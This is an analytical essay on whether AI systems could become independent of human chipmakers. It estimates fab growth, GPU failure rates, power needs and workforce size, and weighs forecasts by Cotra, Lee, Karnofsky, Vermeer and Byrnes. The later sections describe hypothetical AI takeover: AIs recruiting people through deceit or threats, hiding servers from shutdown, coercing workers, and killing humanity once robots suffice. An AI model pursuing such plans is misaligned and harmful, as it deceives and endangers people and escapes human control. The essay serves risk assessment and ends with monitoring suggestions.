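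A leading-edge fab earns back its cost more slowly than the average factory. The $28 billion fab from the first section makes 600,000 wafers a year. If each sells for $20,000 and 70 percent of this is value added, the fab adds $8.4 billion a year and takes 3.3 years to match its cost. Both assumptions are rough, but TSMC's high profits make this time shorter than it would be if chips sold closer to cost.

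The time needed to build a fab matters even more, because TSMC's new fabs take three to five years to reach full output. Advanced chip capacity doubles every 5.3 years at the normal growth rate given by the Samsung engineer in the previous section, and every 4.1 years at the engineer's highest estimate for growth with fast AI and good humanoid robots.

For lithography, the ratio of capital to value gives far too short a doubling time. ASML's buildings and equipment have a book value of less than €10 billion, and its gross profit in 2025 was about €17 billion, so by this ratio ASML could double in about seven months. But it has sold a little over 300 EUV machines in total, and at the 2025 rate of 48 a year, doubling that number would take six or seven years. ASML needs relatively little capital because its suppliers do much of the work, and they would have to grow too.

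ASML could presumably build more if demand were high enough, so six or seven years isn't a physical limit. But the manufacturing average is a poor guide to fabs and lithography tools. Even with capable robots, a doubling time of four to five years is more plausible for chips in the near term.

Slow growth in chip production might not limit the number of robots at first. Forethought says that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when it wrote. Ten doublings would bring them to about 100 million, and these could use processors diverted from the more than one billion phones made each year. Chips could become the limit later, or if the AI that controls the robots needs many accelerators. Forethought acknowledges that one slow-growing kind of capital could slow the growth of the rest.

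### What has been built

Programmers have written software that copies itself, and in the 1950s researchers built simple mechanical devices that could copy themselves from ready-made parts in special surroundings. No machine or factory has yet copied itself, including its chips, from raw materials.

Partial versions of self-copying factories exist. The RepRap 3D printer can print its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors. By 2016 Ellery's group had built motor prototypes and printed steel layers for a motor core, but not a complete motor. It had also used ordinary components to build a small robot that avoided obstacles with a circuit of two artificial neurons. Metzger's colleagues had tested lunar excavators and oxygen-extraction equipment on a Hawaiian volcano.

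Factories where robots help make robots are much older. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company FANUC planned to open in 1980, with 100 supervisors and an expected output of about $70 million in its first year. It was an early example of how few people robot assembly might need, but the plant presumably bought its chips and most of its materials.

None of the complete designs has been built. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), which reviews earlier proposals for self-copying spacecraft, found none that anyone could build with current technology. It suggests partial copying as a first step. Robert Mueller, one of Metzger's co-authors, has since worked on a more modest plan. *Lunar Innovation Park*, by Hilburger, Gelino and Mueller, covers the first infrastructure for a lunar economy.

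*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calls it credible that engineers could combine robotic assembly, 3D printing and testing for a limited range of products within the next few decades. An industry that ran unattended would also have to renew its precision hardware and measuring instruments, and extra steel could not replace missing electronics or motors.

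## What the numbers mean for AI systems becoming independent of humans

AI systems could take power without making any new chips, because most of the AI chips already installed should keep working for years. To hold power for decades, they would need somebody to make replacements, and to outlive humanity, they would need to make replacements without people. The size of the chip workforce therefore matters much more for some AI risks than for others.

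### Cotra's definition and forecast

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone that she hoped would be clearer than "artificial general intelligence". The population includes AI systems and the chips, power plants, robots and factories they depend on. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

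The definition depends on where AI has been deployed as well as on what it can do. If people still ran all the power plants, an AI that knew how to run them might not get robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra accepts this dependence on deployment because she expects AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it.

The definition requires the AI population to expand. At first the AIs could run more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but later they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build power plants. An AI population that could replace its worn-out chips but never add more would not meet the definition, though it could still outlive humans.

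Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. She also expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

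A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three milestones along the path. If h is the share of an industry's output that would be lost by removing all its people, then h has always been 100 percent in every major industry, since even the best tractors need farmers to run them.

- Adequacy is the point where h first drops below 100 percent, so that machines alone produce something, however little.
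- Parity is the point where removing the AIs would cut output more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the point where h becomes negative because people only get in the way, as they now do in chess.

Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes fabs, toolmakers and power plants. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from far less data, so automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. She places supremacy in production well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient.

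### Lee's reply

Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. In his conversation with Cotra, he gives a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main doubt is about robots, because their hands are clumsy and they aren't durable. He points out that a human body can work for decades and heal from cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He also thinks physical products spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, after seeing Starship's robots deliver lunch to students, he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, though the company has grown a lot since then.

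Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mostly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, as was the case with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make the robots that factories already produce more useful. Lee partly agrees. He thinks large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most tasks, though the world's machines might need to be redesigned with bigger knobs.

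Lee estimates that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Production data support this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, limits humanoid output to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current production. That puts current production at around 17,000 a year. Output of comparable mature products has doubled every 10 to 16 months. If humanoid production grew at that pace and the supply of reducers kept up, it would reach 100 million a year in 10 to 17 years.

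But it would reach a million a year in only five to eight years. People therefore disagree about the dates partly because they disagree about how many robots the AIs would need.

### Tens of millions of people, or thousands?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees, but neither gives a calculation. The earlier estimate for AI chips was 28,000 direct jobs, or 188,000 with the usual multiplier. Cotra's guess is more than 50 times the larger figure.

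The job estimate is AI's share of the work in a world where billions of other people maintain the roads and supply electricity. Cotra asks how many people could die without affecting the AIs, so her figure has to include farmers, miners, electricians and everyone else the 188,000 depend on. It also covers data centres and power plants.

She thinks the number of people needed matters because AI systems that relied on a million people would need something like the cooperation of a society, whereas if they needed a few thousand, a small group of willing helpers or coerced workers might be enough. These people might not need special skills, because an AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces while millions of robots did most of the physical work.

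Lee thinks an AI could run a society in this way at least a decade before robots could do everything, assuming people put up with it. But he thinks thousands of people would be too few, because the remaining human tasks are scattered around the world. If the AIs need a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles and thread cables through crawl spaces. He isn't sure of the total, and mentions millions, tens of millions and hundreds of millions as possibilities.

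A rough formula shows how much the scattering adds:

people = sites × posts per site × 5

Each post that robots can't fill takes five people to cover all shifts. If the chip supply chain has 3,000 sites, which is towards the upper end of the earlier estimate, and each site has one such post, the total is 15,000 people. With ten posts per site, it is 150,000. Reaching ten million would take two million posts. That is conceivable if the count includes every mine, farm, port and stretch of power line, but it is unlikely for a supply chain that serves only AI.

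Lee's objection also overlooks travel and storage. A task that comes up once a year doesn't need a resident worker, because one crew could visit many sites. The AIs could also stockpile a mineral instead of mining it continuously. Still, scattered workers would be harder to coerce. Guarding 15,000 people in one compound is much easier than guarding five people at each of 3,000 sites, where any group could escape, sabotage the plant or tell somebody.

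### Taking power, keeping it and outliving people

Three claims about AI often get mixed up, and they depend on chip production to very different degrees.

| Claim | Chips the AI would need | People it would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take power over humanity | Those that already exist | Perhaps some allies |
| AI could keep power while people do the physical work | Replacements from ordinary fabs | The chip workforce and the society that supports it |
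| AI could survive human extinction | Replacements from fabs without people, before the old chips run out | None |

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that AIs could take power from humans. He estimates that whoever trained the first AI with human-level abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could earn money online and recruit people through payment, promises, deceit or threats. These people could then rent property and servers where the AIs would be safe from shutdown. None of these steps requires a fab, and a takeover that succeeded within a year or two would be over before many of the AIs' chips failed.

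AI systems would eventually need fabs to keep power, but ordinary human workers could run them. Most people in the chip industry would presumably go to work as long as they were paid and could buy food. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

AI systems would need chip production without people only if they were to survive human extinction. Michael Vermeer led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause extinction at RAND, an American research organisation, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, and tried to refute this by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change.

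The researchers concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus warheads. A combination of engineered pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. An AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable by secretly producing a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide.

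According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to get human help while hiding its plans, and the ability to carry on without human support. The last condition is weaker than Cotra's self-sufficiency, because the AI would only have to keep running until it had killed the last survivors. That might take years, but existing chips could be enough.

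Cotra argues that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, because otherwise they would destroy themselves too. But an AI that didn't care about its own future, or that wrongly believed it could survive without humans, might not wait.

Killing almost everyone would be nearly as bad for chip production as killing everyone. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen with 99.99 percent lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive. If workers in the chip industry died at the same rate, about 200 of its two million would survive, scattered across several continents, and ASML would have four or five of its 44,000 employees left.

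An AI that wanted to survive would therefore do better to build its own industry first. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI gets governments and companies to build up a robot industry, which makes about a million robots a month in 2028. The AI kills humanity only in 2030, when it no longer needs people. That production rate is 24 times the 500,000 humanoids a year that the current supply of reducers would allow. Some of the scenario's robots aren't humanoids, and superintelligent AI might remove the bottleneck, but 2028 looks very early.

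### How long the existing chips would last

If chips fail at random and nobody replaces them, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−ft)

where N₀ is the number at the start and f is the share that fails each year. Lockwood explains that this exponential curve applies when the chance of failure doesn't depend on a component's history. Half of the chips remain after ln 2 / f years. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, that is 7.7 years.

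The 9 percent comes from Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which used data from Meta. Meta trained an AI model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 54 days and had 148 interruptions from faults in the processors and 72 from faults in their memory. That is 220 faults, or 9 percent of the accelerators per year. But many faults go away after a restart, so the rate of permanent failures must be lower.

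Better data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that today's AI accelerators developed from. Of these, 1,127 lost contact with the rest of the computer at least once, and 3,093 had a memory error that the chip couldn't correct. In all, 22 percent failed at least once. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, which gives a failure rate of about 4 percent a year. This probably overstates permanent losses too, since some processors failed more than once and so must have been put back into service.

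Cooling made a big difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Cold air entered the cabinets from below, so the lowest GPUs ran coolest. Based on the survival curves, Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the lowest of each cabinet's three cages survived for three years. After six years, over 90 percent of the GPUs in the coolest positions were still working, compared with a little over 60 percent in the warmest.

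| Evidence | Failures per year | Years until half remain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's H100s, counting every fault | 9% | 7.7 |
| Titan, all positions, first failures | About 4% | About 17 |
| Titan, warmest positions in the lowest cage | Up to 8.5% | At least 8 |
| Titan, coolest positions in the lowest cage | Under 1.8% | More than 39 |

The longer times in this table are extrapolations, and they may be overestimates because old chips wear out. If 95 percent of the GPUs in the warmest positions also survived the first three years, they failed at an average of up to 15 percent a year in the next three. The exponential formula uses a constant failure rate, so it doesn't account for this increase.

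Reports that AI chips last longer are more convincing than claims that they wear out in one to three years, although the newest chips draw more power and nobody has yet run them for long. Google has reported that some of its own AI chips were still fully in use after eight years. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip that came out in 2020. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traces that claim to an anonymous interview, apparently for a firm that pays insiders for their answers, and gives several counterexamples.

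### Replacement need and current output

Each year, fN chips have to be replaced. Epoch AI measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The stock had tripled that year, so about 13 million were new.

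Quarterly sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That implies sales of about 33 million in 2026 and a stock of about 53 million at the end of the year. (Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from the stock, but few have been retired so far.) At a failure rate of 4 percent, replacing the losses would take 2.1 million a year, or a little over three weeks of 2026 production. At 9 percent it would take 4.8 million, or about seven and a half weeks.

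In terms of Cotra's milestones, production without people could sustain the stock if

(1 − h)Q ≥ fN

where Q is current output. With Q at 33 million, h could be as high as 94 percent at the lower failure rate and 86 percent at the higher one. AI systems would therefore not need to run the chip industry well. Automated production would have to be only slightly better than Cotra's adequacy to keep the present number of chips going. The same condition also has to hold for robots, power equipment and the hundreds of kinds of tools and parts that fabs use, and a failure in any of them could stop the rest.

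An AI population that ran a smaller fleet would have much more time. A million accelerators failing at 4 percent a year need 40,000 replacements annually. The other 52 million, kept in storage, would last 1,300 years if they didn't age. They do age, so the real limit would be how long chips, capacitors and solder joints last in storage, probably a few decades for most of them.

### Power and cooling

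AI chips need electricity, and if all the people who run power plants and deliver fuel vanished, the electricity would stop long before the chips did. Most grids would probably fail within days or weeks. The AI chips sold by early 2026 could draw over 10 gigawatts (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*), and a data centre typically uses about twice as much as its chips because of cooling and other equipment (Epoch AI, *AI chip sales*). By July 2026 the total had reached tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's consumption (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

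Even with power, other equipment would break. If an accelerator works only while its power supply and cooling also work, and nobody repairs anything, the failure rates add up:

f = f(chip) + f(power) + f(cooling)

If chip faults disable 4 percent of accelerators a year, and we guess 5 percent for power supply faults and 10 percent for pump and fan faults, the total failure rate is 19 percent a year. Without repairs, half of the accelerators would be out of action after 3.6 years, compared with 17 years if only the chips failed. Robots that could replace parts such as pumps would restore most of that lost time, so an AI population would need maintenance robots well before it needed a fab.

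Titan's long chip lifetimes also depended on human maintenance. Over nearly seven years, its operators had to do three rounds of rework on its 18,688 GPUs, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on a newer system with A100 and H100 accelerators. It projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover the machines that are down at any given time.

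### Rebuilding from what is left

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks AI could become independent of humans from a very small start. He imagines that everyone on Earth has died and one AI with the abilities of a brilliant scientist is left, with one chip to run on, a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar panels last about 30 years, and there would be graphics chips in homes and data centres everywhere. Byrnes accepts that the AIs would need a long time to rebuild a chip industry, but thinks they could take as long as they liked.

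One reply is that robots and solar equipment depend on the same supply chains as everything else, so they would decay without fuel, spare parts and trade, and a collapse of the power grid would stop any rebuilding within weeks. This objection is strong against a plan that needs today's large data centres, but much weaker against Byrnes's scenario, where the AI runs on solar panels that aren't connected to the grid.

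The robots are the weaker part of the scenario. Their number grows only if each robot can build or restore more than one other during its working life. If a robot lasts two years, building its replacement from scrap must take less than two years of robot work, including the search for parts. Lee thinks an AI that needed only a thousand robots could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week. This works as long as there are enough motors and batteries to salvage.

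Byrnes also assumes that an AI with human abilities fits on roughly one chip, whereas today's leading models run on several. Each accelerator chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so eight need around 11 kilowatts. That is the average output of about 150 ordinary solar panels, with batteries for the night. A few robots could probably maintain a system of that size. A million accelerators would need 19 million panels.

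For the chip industry itself, Byrnes suggests replacing EUV lithography with electron beams, which can draw finer patterns with much simpler machines. They are far too slow for companies, but an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with them. The time to expose one wafer is

t = D × A / I

where D is the electric charge each square centimetre of resist needs, A the area and I the beam current. With typical values of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and 10 nanoamperes, one layer on a 300-millimetre wafer takes about 80 days. Twenty fine layers take 1,600 days. The 1,200 wafers a month for a fleet of a million accelerators would keep about 64,000 machines busy, and all of them would need maintenance. A fleet of a thousand accelerators would need only 64. Byrnes's idea therefore looks reasonable for a small AI population and very laborious for a large one. It also replaces only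 one of the nine families of tools in a fab.

The AIs might not need silicon. Cotra gives some weight to a path in which superintelligent AI directs people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. She imagines that AIs might eventually run on something like bacteria, made from common elements and able to double within hours. Byrnes similarly argues that brains are proof that computers can grow from ordinary nutrients. Lee thinks such technology is possible but might take decades to develop.

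If this kind of computer worked, the number of people and factories behind today's chips would no longer matter. Nobody has built a prototype that could run an AI, so it is much harder to estimate when one could be ready than when a fab could. The AI would also need people or robots to carry out the experiments, and working chips to run on in the meantime.

### Would dependence on human chipmakers restrain AI?

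In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that a superintelligent AI will depend on people for at least 10 to 20 years, because it can't quickly replace EUV machines, fabs and the tacit knowledge of their staff. Dnhkng also argues that force wouldn't help, since the AI couldn't extract that knowledge from people who refused to cooperate, and concludes that both sides would do better to make a deal.

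An AI with long-term plans would have good reason not to kill its suppliers or start a war that wrecked their factories. But this doesn't make a takeover less likely. Governments that seize power usually still need farmers and engineers, and most of those people carry on working. An AI could pay its workers well, and many of them might not know that they were working for an AI.

It is also unclear how much of the tacit knowledge the AI would need. According to dnhkng, TSMC's yield at 3 nm is over 90 percent and Samsung's is around 50 percent, even though both companies use the same machines. This difference shows how valuable experience is to a business, but an operator who only had to replace failed chips could accept a yield like Samsung's.

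The essay also argues on economic grounds that AI could unintentionally destroy its own supply chain. Mass unemployment would reduce spending on electronics, fabs would become unprofitable, and suppliers of things like photoresist would close because AI alone couldn't keep them in business. In this forecast, spending on chips falls from $656 billion in 2024 to $334 billion in 2035, slightly above the $300 billion that dnhkng considers the minimum.

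That minimum is doubtful, because the world's chip industry was building leading-edge fabs long before its annual sales reached $300 billion in 2013, although those fabs were much cheaper. The forecast also assumes that companies would cut their spending on chips when AI was doing most office work and they had more use for chips than ever. The point about shared suppliers is sounder, because a factory that needs a minimum crew can't shrink in proportion to its orders. But an AI that controlled large companies or a government could pay such a factory to stay open.

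Dependence on people also doesn't restrain an AI that doesn't plan decades ahead, and that dependence weakens over time. Samsung and SK hynix want to automate their fabs for their own reasons, so an AI could wait while people removed themselves from the supply chain. People could still use the delay to develop better ways to control AI. Cotra warns against putting off such measures until AI is obviously self-sufficient. She suggests working out what steps each new model would take towards self-sufficiency if it tried to seize power, and watching for signs of them, which might include secret purchases of robots, stockpiles of chips and data centres with their own power supply.
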